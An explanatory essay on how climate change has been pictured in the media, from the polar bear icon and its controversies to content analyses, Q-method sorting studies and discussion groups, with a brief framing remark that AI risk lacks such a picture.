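# Photographs of climate change, from polar bears to human faces, and the missing pictures of AI risk

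## How the polar bear came to stand for climate change

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet, now caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, and the resulting changes in weather, ice and sea. It is hard to photograph because a camera records one place at one moment, while climate is an average over decades. Newspapers, campaigners and scientists have therefore illustrated it with stand-ins. *Visualizing climate change in the media* (Bravo, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a review of two decades of research, describes how these images changed: at first, graphs and model projections; from the late 1990s, photographs of melting glaciers and polar ice; from the mid-2000s, smokestacks, polar bears and staged protests; and more recently, pictures of activists.

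The polar bear became an icon, meaning a picture so widely repeated that it stands for a whole issue. *Bearing Witness* (Born, 2018), a study of *National Geographic* magazine, classes it as a type of picture that editors repeat until the particular example stops mattering, rather than a single famous photograph. Most people who connect bears with climate change could probably not name one photograph that taught them to. No photograph of a real event has come to stand for the risk that AI systems more capable than today's will cause a catastrophe. The history of the polar bear as an icon is therefore a reasonable place to look for what such a picture can do for a cause, and how it can go wrong.

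### What a picture can and cannot do

Researchers who study climate pictures mostly ask about two feelings in the viewer. Salience is the feeling that an issue is important. A parent may skim a year of letters about traffic outside the school, then think about it every morning after a van mounts the kerb there, even though the traffic is much the same. Self-efficacy is the feeling that one can do something about an issue. Someone who has changed a tap washer before is more likely to try to fix a dripping tap instead of putting a bowl under it.

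A person can be very worried about something and still feel unable to do anything about it. In *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery*, a review of how audiences respond to climate pictures, O'Neill (2017) concluded that few pictures, if any, make people feel both worried and able to act.

O'Neill also describes three qualities that set pictures apart from words. One is that pictures are "analogical", meaning that they resemble what they show. The word "sun" looks nothing like the sun, so only someone who has learnt English knows what it refers to, but anyone who has seen the sun or other pictures of it can understand a picture of it. Pictures can therefore cross languages, provided that viewers share enough background to interpret them similarly.

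Pictures also lack syntax, so a picture alone cannot state a cause. In the sentence "climate scientists predict more extreme hot weather", the grammar makes clear who predicts what. Conveying the same message in pictures takes a sequence, perhaps a scientist at a computer model, then a rising graph, then a shimmering sun. O'Neill points out that a viewer could conclude from such a sequence that scientists are trying to alter the sun's output. The viewer or a caption has to supply the causal link.

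The third quality is indexicality, meaning that viewers tend to take a photograph as a direct trace of something that happened, and therefore as true. People can read photographs more critically and ask who chose the angle or who was standing just outside the frame, but O'Neill judges that they often don't. This is a hazard when combined with the missing "because", since a viewer who trusts the photograph may also trust whatever explanation somebody has attached to it.

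### From early warning to emblem

O'Neill divides the history of the polar bear picture into three stages. It began as an early-warning symbol, then activists adopted it, and it ended as a stereotyped shorthand.

Ecologists warned in the early 1990s that climate change could harm polar bears. Andrew Derocher, a biologist at the University of Alberta, co-wrote a 1993 paper that predicted lost habitat, fewer cubs and more conflict with people, according to a history of the symbol in Grist, an American environmental news site. Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice, and an adult needs about two kilograms of seal fat a day, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2008). In places such as Hudson Bay, where the ice melts every summer, the bears wait on land for months, mostly fasting, until it forms again, so a longer ice-free season means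 a longer fast.

Journalists took little notice until 2004, when Derocher and his co-authors concluded in a paper that bears were unlikely to survive if the sea ice vanished completely. "That one kind of went crazy," he told Grist. The Arctic Climate Impact Assessment, an 1,800-page report on warming in the region, came out a few months later.

Born collected *National Geographic*'s feature articles on climate change and on polar bears from 1992 to 2012, and sorted the 72 bear pictures she analysed into six types. Between 1998 and 2004 the magazine favoured close-ups of mothers with cubs and of single bears that seemed to show an emotion. Climate change hardly featured. In a January 1998 article, a bear researcher only wondered whether it might be one reason the animals were losing weight. By February 2004 the magazine was treating climate change as a fact that might tip the balance against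 the bears. Around 2005 the pictures widened to show the Arctic landscape, and their colours turned colder. Family scenes disappeared after that year. From 2007 some pictures explicitly showed bears in danger, and many showed bears on floating ice.

Born thinks it mattered that readers learnt to see the bears as something like people before they saw them threatened. She also points out that the public was already fond of polar bears from Coca-Cola advertisements and children's books, decades after the teddy bear had made bears lovable to Americans. Her analysis is one researcher's grouping of one magazine's pictures, and we can't tell from it what readers felt. But the magazine sold about 7.3 million copies an issue worldwide, so the shift she describes reached many people.

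Meanwhile, in 2005, environmental groups petitioned the George W. Bush administration to list polar bears under the Endangered Species Act, the main American law protecting wildlife at risk of extinction. Sources differ on how far the groups meant to make the bear a symbol. Born, drawing on earlier accounts, presents the petition as a deliberate attempt to make a reluctant government confront climate science. Kassie Siegel, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, which fought the case, told Grist that making bears the symbol of climate change "was the furthest thing from our minds". Both could be true, since the groups could have wanted the government to admit the science without meaning to create a symbol.

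Two images from 2006 helped make the polar bear a symbol of climate change. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* included an animated bear trying to climb onto a patch of ice that broke under it, and *Time* put a stranded bear on the cover of its global warming issue with the words "Be worried. Be very worried."

On 14 May 2008, after a run of lawsuits over missed deadlines, Interior Secretary Dirk Kempthorne announced that the polar bear would be listed as "threatened", meaning that it was likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Kempthorne says polar bear threatened, not endangered* (2008) reported that he took this to be 45 years. As evidence, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Kempthorne Announces Decision to Protect Polar Bears under Endangered Species Act* (2008) cited Arctic sea ice, which in 2007 was 39 per cent below its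 average for 1979 to 2000. All ten climate models that government scientists used projected a loss of more than 30 per cent of September ice by the middle of the century.

Kempthorne paired the listing with measures to stop anyone from using it to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Bush had already argued in April that Congress never meant the Act to regulate the global climate (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2008). Kempthorne promised to issue guidance to wildlife officials that the available science could not connect harm to a listed species with the emissions of any specific facility.

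Fuel burnt in particular places warms the Arctic, the ice shrinks, and the bears go hungry. Kempthorne accepted that shrinking ice threatened the bears but refused to apply the law to particular sources of emissions. A photograph of a bear on a floe similarly shows the ice and the animal but not where the emissions came from. The bear became a famous symbol of climate change all the same. *Polar Bear Is Named 'Threatened'* (Eilperin, 2008), the *Washington Post*'s report the next morning, already called polar bears the iconic symbol of global warming's impact. By the end of 2009, O'Neill was photographing protesters' bears at a climate march in Melbourne, and campaigners had brought others to the UN climate conference in Copenhagen.

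### A collage in *Science* and a starving bear on film

In May 2010 *Science* published *Climate Change and the Integrity of Science* (Gleick, 2010), a letter in which 255 members of the US National Academy of Sciences protested against political attacks on climate researchers. The letter was about scientists' honesty, which opponents had questioned some months earlier, when hackers released private emails between climate scientists and opponents used them to allege fraud. Beside the letter, the editors ran a picture of a lone polar bear on a small ice floe.

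The polar bear picture that *Science* ran with a letter on climate was a composite. iMediaEthics' *Science journal runs fake photo with Climate letter, neglects to disclose* found that the picture agency had labelled it "a photoshop design". The bear, the floe, the ocean and the sky were all real, but had never been in one place. The agency also stocked a version with a penguin instead of the bear. Critics quickly mocked the picture, and the columnist Don Surber wrote, "Photoshopped photos, Photoshopped data, Photoshopped science." The journal admitted an editorial error, acknowledged that the picture was a collage, and replaced it with an unaltered photograph of two bears on a floe by Paul Nicklen, a *National Geographic* photographer.

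Peter Gleick, the letter's lead author, argued in the Huffington Post that the editors, not the authors, had picked the picture, and that opponents were attacking the art to avoid the content. Others who accepted the science thought he was missing the point. *Revkin, Gleick and Olson on the Gang Who Couldn't Shoot Straight* (Pielke, 2010), a blog post by a frequent critic of climate campaigners, collected their responses. The journalist Andrew Revkin agreed that the mistake did not weaken the letter, but warned that hard-won public understanding could be lost "glitch by glitch". Randy Olson, who made a comedy film about global warming, wrote more bluntly that to nearly everyone the word "Photoshop" means that somebody does not care about the truth.

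Gleick was right that a stock picture is no evidence either way about sea ice, but Olson understood how viewers respond to one. Because of indexicality, the physical link between a photograph and its subject, people expect a photograph to be a record, and the signatories were asking for the same kind of trust. People don't expect this of a drawing, so a drawing of a bear would have caused no scandal.

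The honest replacement could still mislead, though more subtly. Polar bears live on sea ice, so a bear on a floe may be where it belongs, but a viewer who doesn't know this may think it is stranded. Born notes that the usual picture shows no immediate danger to the animal, although people are right to take from it that melting ice threatens the species.

A second controversy involved unaltered footage. In 2017 Nicklen and Cristina Mittermeier, co-founders of the ocean conservation group SeaLegacy, found an emaciated bear at a deserted camp on Somerset Island in the Canadian Arctic. (Grist places the encounter in Manitoba, but Mittermeier was there.) Mittermeier (2018), *Starving-Polar-Bear Photographer Recalls What Went Wrong*, shows how the explanation attached to the footage changed. Nicklen posted the film on Instagram with the words "This is what starvation looks like." He added that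 scientists feared for the species, wondered whether other bears would die this way, and urged people to cut their carbon emissions, but he did not claim that climate change was killing this bear. *National Geographic* then published the film in December 2017 with subtitles that opened "This is what climate change looks like," with "climate change" in the magazine's yellow.

The video became the most viewed on the magazine's website. Mittermeier's team estimated that the footage reached 2.5 billion people, but she doesn't explain how they arrived at that number.

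Scientists who reviewed the coverage for the fact-checking site Science Feedback objected that polar bears commonly die of starvation and that nobody knew why this one was starving. *National Geographic* edited the video's text on 1 June 2018, and in its August issue acknowledged that it "went too far" in drawing a definite connection to climate change, since there was no way to know for certain why the bear was close to death. Mittermeier agreed that she could not blame climate change for this bear's condition, and thought it was perhaps a mistake not to have told viewers that the team "were looking for a picture that foretold the future". She still maintained that a warming Arctic will strand more bears on land, where they starve. The bear swam away round a bend in the shore, and nobody on the team saw him die.

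So in 2018 the magazine and the photographer could defend a claim about polar bears as a species, but not the caption about this one bear. Most climate photographs have a similar problem, because warming changes how often a kind of harm happens and a photograph shows only one case. Mittermeier's complaint that her team had "lost control of the narrative" is partly fair. But a film of a dying animal above an appeal to cut emissions already invites viewers to blame climate change, and *National Geographic*'s editors wrote down what many viewers would have concluded anyway.

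### For and against the bear

By then the picture had become overused. In April 2017 a British newspaper ran an April Fool's story about polar bears turning up in Scotland. Derocher says that by around 2018 you could not find a literate person who had not heard about polar bears and climate change.

Defenders of the image can use that remark to support it. Few symbols in environmental politics have become as familiar as the polar bear, and it became familiar when climate change was mostly shown in charts. People like polar bears, and Derocher doubts that anyone could have made a similar symbol of the polar cod, an unremarkable fish on which most of the Arctic food web depends. Born, who is otherwise critical, thinks the bear gave an abstract process a face and a place.

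The defenders' best point is that the threat is real. Kristin Laidre, an ecologist at the University of Washington, told Grist that twenty years ago the bear was one of the main sources of evidence that climate change was happening. Arctic sea ice has declined by an average of 13 per cent a decade over the past four decades. She reports that bears in Baffin Bay, between Canada and Greenland, are thinner and less healthy and have fewer cubs. The losses vary by region, though, which the pictures hardly showed. The Beaufort Sea population may have fallen by as much as half, while the one in the neighbouring Chukchi Sea appears to be doing fine, and some bears have learnt to hunt in open water.

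The most common complaint about the polar bear picture is that its subject is distant, because the Arctic is far from nearly everyone who sees it and the victim is an animal. Kate Manzo, who studies images and international development at Newcastle University, doubts that a single picture of a polar bear could ever convey a global issue. Climate Outreach, a group that advises on climate communication, objects that the picture doesn't give viewers a sense that they can help. It asks readers to imagine that their friend is a polar bear whose house is melting. They would want to help but have no idea how. Tests on audiences have found the picture divisive.

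The standard picture of a polar bear in an empty white landscape leaves out the Inuit and other northerners who live alongside the bears, hunt them and sometimes have to defend themselves against them. Born argues that this absence silences them, and that using a lone animal to represent all humanity hides who caused the warming and who suffers most from it. In Radio Canada International's *National Geographic polar bear apology proves colonialist attitudes towards Inuit remain* (2018), northerners said the 2018 apology was itself evidence of how outsiders regard the Inuit. O'Neill (2025), in *The Visual Life of Climate Change*, now argues for moving beyond both polar bears and wildfires, towards pictures closer to viewers' own lives.

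These complaints are about what a picture leaves out, and they do not establish that a different picture would work better. A photograph of a farmer on cracked soil or a family in a flooded kitchen also cannot show what caused the drought or flood, and viewers will still take it as a plain record. The critics expect pictures of people to make viewers feel that the problem is nearer and more important, or feel more able to act. Researchers can test this by comparing how viewers respond to pictures of people and pictures of bears.

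## What climate pictures the public is shown

People were the most common subject of climate pictures in British, American and Australian newspapers around 2010, according to one count, and most of those people were politicians. Critics of polar bear pictures usually ask for pictures of people instead, which makes it sound as if people were missing from climate coverage.

### How to count pictures

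Such findings come from content analysis, in which researchers sort a defined set of published pictures into fixed categories and report how many fall into each. Most of the difficulty lies in choices that readers of the final percentages don't see.

To choose pictures for a study of newspaper coverage from 2001 to 2009, O'Neill used a text database to list every article in three British and two American newspapers that mentioned "climate change" or "global warming" at least three times. In a trial, the database's graphics search missed pictures that had run and listed others that did not exist, so she looked the articles up on microfilm. She discarded those without a picture and those not really about climate, which left almost 5,000. She then went through these in date order, taking every third article from the *Guardian* and a set fraction from the papers with similarly heavy coverage,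 so that years with more coverage supplied more of the sample. The final set held 1,278 pictures.

Studies also differ in how they categorize pictures. O'Neill put each picture under one main heading: people, causes, impacts, solutions, science and technology, or protest. A photograph of a minister wading down a flooded street therefore has to count as either a person or an impact. Rebich-Hespanha, Rice and colleagues, in *Image Themes and Frames in U.S. Print News Stories about Climate Change*, had coders assign each picture every theme they saw in it, from a list of 118. The researchers then used a clustering program to find themes that tended to occur together, and treated the 42 resulting groups as frames, or recurring ways of presenting the issue. One picture can belong to several frames, so the frame percentages add up to well over 100 and can't be compared directly with O'Neill's.

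Researchers also have to show that the sorting isn't just one person's opinion. The usual check is for two or more people to sort the same pictures separately and compare results, but raw agreement flatters rare categories. Suppose two coders go through 100 pictures looking for energy efficiency. Each finds two, and only one picture is on both lists. They agree on 98 pictures out of 100, nearly all of them pictures in which neither saw anything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

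alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Here the coders disagreed on 2 per cent of the pictures. If they had scattered the same labels at random, they would have disagreed on about 3.9 per cent, so alpha is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Rebich-Hespanha and colleagues had this problem with the same theme, energy efficiency. Their coders agreed 99 per cent of the time on whether a picture was about it, but alpha was 0.32. Their average alpha across all 118 themes was 0.86, and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

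A high alpha means that another trained coder would probably sort the pictures the same way, though a newspaper reader, who has not read the codebook, might sort them differently.

### Mostly politicians

O'Neill's 2013 count covered 13 newspapers and more than 1,600 pictures. (Her later papers date the newspapers to 2010 in one place and 2011 in another.) O'Neill reports that 48 per cent of the articles included a picture of an identifiable person, and that 28 per cent of the images showed a politician. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of articles and the second a share of images, but politicians were clearly the largest group. Impact images, which show damage linked to climate change, made up 23 per cent of the British coverage, 16 per cent of the American and 7 per cent of the Australian. In *Getting the picture*, a set of teaching slides, O'Neill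 (2025) adds that newspapers showed little protest and few solutions, either for cutting emissions or for adapting to a warmer climate.

Rebich-Hespanha and colleagues studied 350 pictures from 200 articles in 11 American newspapers and magazines, using archives from 1969 to September 2009. Government and politics was the most common frame, in 34 per cent of the pictures. Climate science and scientists appeared in 21 per cent, as did measurements of things such as emissions. Melting ice, polar bears and penguins together appeared in 6 per cent, as did the Earth seen from space.

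That 6 per cent is low for the most famous symbol of climate change. O'Neill also found few bears in American newspapers, both around 2010 and in the decade before. Many people probably saw the bear in films, on magazine covers and on campaign posters, most of which a count of newspaper pictures misses.

In light of these figures, the critics' request is also more specific than "show people." A photo editor in 2010 could have followed that instruction with a picture of a minister at a lectern. The critics want fewer pictures of people who argue about climate policy and more of people who live with floods and heat or are doing something about them.

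The counts are weakest for ordinary people. Rebich-Hespanha and colleagues' coders marked a "regular" people theme in at least a fifth of the pictures, but the researchers had defined it too loosely to give a firm estimate of how common the corresponding frame was. Many of these people were barely noticeable in the background behind somebody more important. Those in focus were generally suffering from the conditions around them or trying to do something about those conditions. The pictures rarely showed the inside of people's homes, where they have the most control over what they do, or the executives who decide how companies produce energy.

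### How the mix changed

In O'Neill's sample of newspaper pictures from 2001 to 2009, pictures of politicians were scarce at the start of the decade, especially in 2003, but from 2005 all five newspapers used them. Politicians averaged 16 per cent of the pictures over the whole period, while scientists, business leaders and celebrities each averaged 3 per cent or less.

The share of impact images fell over the 2000s. Before the middle of the decade, they made up as much as half of the climate pictures in some British papers. In 2002, pictures of ice made up a quarter of those in the *Daily Mail* and the *Telegraph*, and they rarely included people. Images of solutions rose from almost none in 2001 and 2002 to 13 per cent by the end of the decade. The early percentages are shaky because newspapers then ran so few climate pictures that a handful more or fewer could change the figures.

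O'Neill interprets the change as a shift between two frames. The "distancing" frame shows climate change as something far away, with pictures such as a wall of Antarctic ice. The "contested" frame shows it as a quarrel among powerful people. The contested frame was common in 2001, when George W. Bush took the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions. It then almost vanished, and grew again from 2005 as the political dispute intensified. By 2009, the year of the Copenhagen conference and the hacked emails, the two frames were about equally common. Pictures of faces therefore became more common as climate change became a political fight, and editors had an ordinary reason to print them, since the stories were about what politicians had said and done.

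Polar bear pictures are harder to count properly. They became more frequent after 2005, mainly in the *Mail* and the *Telegraph*, but from 2007 both papers also used them as jokes. The *Mail* used the same photograph, of a bear clinging to a small floe, to illustrate "Don't panic (much)" in 2008 and "10 mad ways to save the planet" in 2009. The *Telegraph* printed a winking bear, with a caption that presented it as a sceptic weighing up the evidence. A coder who recorded only what each picture shows would count these together with the bears in sincere reports on starvation. O'Neill could tell them apart because she also read the headlines and captions. The *Guardian* avoided bears where it could, according to Leo Hickman, who used to work there.

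### Heatwaves at the beach

A picture's tone can conflict with that of its article. In *Visual portrayals of fun in the sun in European news outlets*, O'Neill, Hayes and colleagues studied pictures from news coverage of the heatwaves that struck much of Europe in the summer of 2019. They chose five of the most visited news sites in each of France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, and kept only heatwave articles that made some link to climate change. They took the picture at the top of each article, 245 in all, and coded its subject and whether it made the heat look enjoyable or worrying.

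The most common kind of picture showed people having fun in or beside water. It accounted for 33 per cent of the British pictures, 27 per cent of the Dutch, 26 per cent of the French and 22 per cent of the German. Across the four countries, 31 per cent of the pictures had a positive mood, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the articles. The French site *20 Minutes* put a picture of children in a city splash park above an article explaining the national heat plan, which the government created after about 15,000 people died in the summer of 2003. The *Daily Mail* reported that a heatwave had killed three swimmers, and showed a smiling young woman leaning back into a fountain.

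Another large group of pictures conveyed heat through glaring suns, red weather maps and thermometers. They made up 68 per cent of the German coverage, 45 per cent of the French, and less in the other two countries. These pictures suggested danger but contained few people, mostly in silhouette.

The bathers complicate the case for showing ordinary people. They are close to home for European readers, yet O'Neill and colleagues conclude that such pictures misrepresent the risk, because heat is most dangerous to people who are old, very young, ill or poor, and the coverage seldom showed heat from their point of view. One Dutch regional outlet, *Algemeen Dagblad*, did better, showing elderly residents eating ice cream in a care home, a fed-up family sitting in front of a fan, and an air-conditioned town hall that had opened its doors to vulnerable people. The other nineteen outlets showed almost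 no images of solutions.

The sample is small, about 60 pictures a country on average, so a few more beach pictures would shift the national figures. The four coders reached a passable alpha of 0.74 for subject matter on a trial batch of 20 pictures. The gap between 31 per cent and under 1 per cent is too large to come from either the small sample or coder disagreement. O'Neill and colleagues can only guess at the reasons. They suggest that editors work fast, rely on global image libraries, want an attractive thumbnail that people will click on, and sometimes use readers' photographs.

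### Search engines and social media

Image searches for climate change show different pictures from those in news stories. For *According to Google Images*, a 2022 summer school project at the University of Amsterdam, researchers collected the top-ranked results for "climate change" in Australia, the Netherlands, Nigeria, China, Mexico and Brazil. They chose six countries that were unlike one another, but a small number of stock images ranked high repeatedly. Many were split down the middle, with a ruined landscape on the left and a green one on the right. The researchers described Google's version of climate change as "time-less, place-less, human-less and cause-less".

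This was a short project, and its explanation that Google favours images which fit a generic idea of climate change is inferred from the top results. Google may instead rank images highly because many websites already use them. Either way, a student in Lagos looking for a picture for a presentation would find much the same stock art as one in Amsterdam, and few of the pictures would show people.

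On social media, users choose the pictures, and there are too many to sort by hand, so researchers now use programs that assign each picture to a category. *Global Dynamics of Climate Change Imagery* (December 2025), the largest such study, used automated analysis on over three million images posted on Twitter, now X, between 2019 and 2022. It compared how different ways of picturing climate change were associated with emotional responses and engagement across several languages. Samples this large let researchers compare more languages and years than a team working from microfilm could cover.

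A large sample doesn't correct errors in how the images are sorted, though. Prasse, Kleinmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Climate Action*, tested several programs on climate tweets from 2019. Two people labelled 500 images as positive, neutral or negative, settling their differences by discussion. Three programs matched their labels for 42, 56 and 60 per cent of the images. Labelling every image neutral would have scored 46 per cent, because 229 of the 500 were neutral. All three programs also labelled too many images positive; the weakest chose 293, compared with 122 for the human labellers. Programs may be much better at recognising a flood or a wind turbine than at judging mood, but researchers can't yet rely on software like this to tell whether climate pictures on X are hopeful or bleak.

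Prasse and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between picture and text as in the heatwave coverage. In 31 of the 500 tweets, a positive picture came with negative text. Many of these showed prominent people, such as Prince William or the activist Greta Thunberg, with text accusing them of hypocrisy.

In *Viral climate imagery*, Walter and colleagues studied the climate pictures that spread furthest on Twitter in the same four years. These pictures had much in common with those in the press, even though anyone could post on Twitter. They seldom showed marginalised groups, or ways of adapting to climate change or limiting it. Accounts from the United States dominated, as did media and political accounts with more followers than average. The pictures fell into five groups: celebrities, protests, politics, the effects of climate change, and visualisations of it.

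*Social media logics and visualizing climate change* found that social media users often posted images made up mainly of text, but engaged more with pictures of protest. The pictures themselves may not have caused the higher engagement. Popular accounts may post more protest pictures, or post them on days when a march is already in the news, and bots were also active in the discussion.

### Which countries and media researchers have covered

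All of these findings come from a fairly narrow part of the world's media. Bravo and colleagues searched two large databases for research published between 2005 and 2024 on climate pictures in the media, and kept 118 studies. They describe adding four much-cited papers that the search had missed, which would make 122, but they give the final total as 124. More than half of the studies appeared in the last five years of the period.

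Traditional media, such as newspapers, magazines, television and film, made up 59 per cent of the media types studied, and social media 28 per cent. Only six studies combined the two. The United States was the most studied country, with 38 studies, followed by the United Kingdom with 30 and Germany with 21. India had ten and South Africa nine. The studies covered 48 countries in total, but largely because one covered 21 countries and another 15.

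Some of this tilt comes from the review, since Bravo and colleagues looked only for publications in English and would have missed a Portuguese-language study of Brazilian newspapers. Still, most climate communicators read the English-language literature, and the advice they take from it rests mainly on what American, British and German editors printed. Politicians may also dominate climate pictures in Lagos or Jakarta, but these counts can't establish it.

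### What counts leave out

Bravo and colleagues also tallied research methods. Of 178 entries, 73 were content analysis by hand and three were experiments. Their search required the words "media" or "news", so it may have missed laboratory studies that mention neither. Even so, researchers in this field have counted pictures far more often than they have tested their effects.

A picture's share of the coverage shows how often editors chose it, but not whether readers looked at it, what they thought it meant, or whether it changed their sense that the issue matters or that they can do anything about it. Most of these counts also give a front-page photograph the same weight as a small one on page 17. O'Neill's description of empty polar ice as "distancing" is a trained reader's interpretation, and a *Daily Mail* reader in 2002 may have found a collapsing ice shelf frightening.

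For the same reason, a picture's rarity is not evidence that it would work. Editors may rarely use images of solutions and ordinary faces because they overlooked how powerful these are, or because they tried them and readers ignored them. Rebich-Hespanha and Rice therefore treat the common frames as a starting list, which campaigners could test on particular audiences before deciding what to use and what to avoid. Experimenters have since tested heatwave pictures and Google Images results in this way.

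## How people sort and discuss climate pictures

Researchers can learn directly how people respond to climate pictures by asking them to sort or discuss a set. In sorting studies, people rank the pictures by how strongly each one makes them feel a certain way. In discussion groups, they talk about the pictures with a researcher and with each other. Both methods use few people and take a lot of each person's time.

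Two studies from 2009 raised the problem that climate imagery can put people off, which later studies tried to measure. In *An iconic approach for representing climate change*, O'Neill and Hulme (2009) noted that meeting governments' emissions targets depends partly on people choosing to live differently. They tested reactions to six climate icons in British workshops. Participants judged the polar bear the least relevant of the six, yet a substantial number were strongly attached to it, while others found it so clichéd that they lost interest. *Fear Won't Do It*, by O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole (2009), reported that dramatic pictures catch people's attention but can leave them feeling overwhelmed or helpless.

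### Ranking pictures on a grid

O'Neill, Boykoff and colleagues (2013), in *On the use of imagery for climate change engagement*, used Q-method to study how people sort climate pictures. They held workshops in Norwich, England; Melbourne, Australia; and Boulder, United States. In Q-method, people rank a set of items on a fixed grid, and a statistical program groups those who ranked them alike.

The researchers needed pictures like those the public sees, so they took them from O'Neill's count of newspaper pictures in the same three countries. O'Neill, who has put the materials online for teachers, prints the pictures at postcard size and the grid on a sheet more than a metre long. Each participant places every picture in a space on the grid. Such grids usually have few spaces at the ends and many in the middle, so people have to decide which pictures they feel most strongly about.

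Participants sorted the pictures twice. The first sort used the statement "this image makes me feel climate change is important", which measures salience. The second used "this image makes me feel I can do something about climate change", which measures self-efficacy.

The program then compares people with each other. In an invented example, far smaller than a real study, four people sort nine pictures for salience on a grid with one space at +2, two at +1, three at 0, two at −1 and one at −2.

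| Picture (invented data) | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Shared view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded street | +2 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Cracked soil | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Polar bear | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Protest march | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Solar panels | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Wind farm | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Loft insulation | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Government minister | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
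| Film star | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

To see how alike two people are, multiply their scores for each picture, add up the products and divide by 12, which is the total that anyone's sort gives when multiplied by itself. For Ana and Ben:

correlation = (2×1 + 1×2 + 1×1 + (−1)×(−1) + (−2)×(−2)) ÷ 12 = 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83

The other four products are zero. A correlation of 1 would mean identical sorts, and 0 would mean no relationship. Ana and Chloe also correlate at 0.83, and Ben and Chloe at 0.67. Dev's correlations with the other three are −0.08, −0.25 and 0.08, so his ranking is almost unrelated to theirs.

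Ana, Ben and Chloe therefore share a viewpoint. We can describe it by averaging their three scores for each picture and placing the pictures back in the grid in order of their averages. The flooded street has the highest average, 1.67, and takes the single space at +2. The film star has the lowest and takes the space at −2. The result happens to match Ana's sort exactly, so she is the most typical member of the group. Real studies find the groups with factor analysis, a method for spotting clusters in a table of correlations, and give more weight to the people who fit a group best. Dev's sort isn't a shared viewpoint because nobody else sorted the pictures as he did. If several more people had, the analysis would have found a second viewpoint, perhaps that of people who take a problem seriously once they see somebody working on it.

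The program can't show why a group ranked the pictures as it did, so the researcher has to work that out, usually using what people said while sorting.

### Important or doable

O'Neill and colleagues found very similar results within and across the three workshops, and suggested that there may be one mainstream way of seeing climate pictures. In the salience sort, participants ranked pictures of climate impacts high, including a flood seen from the air, a melting ice sheet, drought-cracked ground, deforestation and a coral reef. They ranked the same pictures low in the self-efficacy sort.

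For self-efficacy, participants favoured pictures of energy and transport, such as solar panels, a wind farm and an electric car, but these did little for salience. A picture of home insulation did especially well in Boulder. A traffic jam did well in Norwich and Melbourne, perhaps because it suggested that drivers could take the train instead. The polar bear and a graph of rising temperatures did reasonably well for salience but not for self-efficacy.

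Pictures of politicians are the staple of newspaper coverage, but participants everywhere ranked them, along with pictures of celebrities, very low for salience. Participants in Melbourne also ranked both low for self-efficacy. O'Neill concluded from these workshops that few pictures, if any, raise both salience and self-efficacy. She and her colleagues advised communicators to decide which of the two they want to raise.

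The method didn't force that conclusion, because participants did the two sorts separately and could have put the same picture at the top of both. But a fixed grid only records rankings. If a flood picture doesn't affect someone's confidence and solar panels raise it slightly, that person will still put the flood low in the self-efficacy sort, because other pictures have taken the high spaces. O'Neill and colleagues write that impact images "undermine" self-efficacy. The rankings support only the weaker claim that people feel less able to act when they look at floods than when they look at solar panels. To find out whether a flood picture lowers confidence, researchers have to compare people who saw it with people who didn't, and some experiments of that kind have found no drop.

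Julia Metag and colleagues repeated the study with 75 people in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, using broadly similar pictures, and published the results in 2016. According to the University of Zurich's project page, *Perception of Climate Change Visuals*, participants again linked pictures of climate impacts with a sense that climate change is important, and pictures of renewable energy and transport with a sense that they could do something about it. They rarely linked the pictures that the media use most with either feeling.

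This is good evidence that the 2013 result does not depend only on one research team or on English-speaking countries. O'Neill says she has always found similar results when running the exercise with students and other groups, though she is speaking from her teaching experience and gives no figures. She suspects that countries are similar because photo agencies such as Getty Images supply the same pictures to newspapers around the world. If so, sorters may agree partly because they have spent years looking at the same stock photographs, and people in countries with a different press might sort the pictures differently.

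The result on politicians may also not apply to every picture of them. Rebich-Hespanha's doctoral research in the United States found that people responded warmly to a photograph of world leaders signing an agreement. O'Neill suggests that viewers may react differently to politicians who are visibly working together than to a politician's face shown without context.

### Four conversations in London and Berlin

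In the summer of 2015, Climate Outreach and psychologists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst held discussion groups and then ran a large survey. Their project has since supplied much of the evidence for using pictures of ordinary people. *Climate visuals* (Chapman, Corner and colleagues, 2016) reported the results in an academic journal, and *Climate Visuals* (Corner, Webster and colleagues) gave practitioners a fuller account with rankings of individual pictures.

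Two groups met in London, with nine people in each, and two in Berlin, with 14 people in all. The researchers recruited them through online advertisements and paid them £35 or €45 for about two hours. The Londoners were 18 to about 80 years old and included a civil servant and a company director. The Berliners were all under 45, and most were students.

A facilitator first asked people about their values and identity. They talked about refugees, poverty and the cost of housing, but no one brought up climate change. When the facilitator raised the subject and asked what picture came to mind, people listed polar bears, melting ice, a burning globe and coal power stations. They then looked at sets drawn from 49 photographs, always starting with the clichéd ones and usually seeing two sets at a time to compare. The photographs had no captions, and the sets were unlabelled.

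The polar bear annoyed people. One participant said it made them angry and compared it to a bad advertisement. It still moved some people, but they felt sympathy for the animal, and one said, "I might donate for the polar bear thingy, but not for global warming." Climate Outreach still credits polar bear images with making people want to act, though mostly to help bears.

Participants most disliked pictures that felt staged, whatever the subject. They called a photograph of children celebrating their school's solar panels "gimmicky". They laughed at a family beaming while a man fitted draught excluders, and one said, "They're a little too excited about the draught excluding." They preferred a picture of a man rolling out insulation in a loft, because it looked like real work. One person said that pictures of politicians made them "almost vomit", though another gave Angela Merkel some credit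 for looking out of an aircraft window at wind turbines, because she seemed to be having an honest moment.

Pictures of protesters also did badly, in groups where nobody denied that people are changing the climate. Participants called a man with a blue-painted face a "frat guy", and objected that a child's foam finger and the balloons at a march were bad for the environment. They made an exception for a young person in Tuvalu, a low-lying country in the Pacific, who held a sign asking the rest of the world for help. They believed this person really was in danger.

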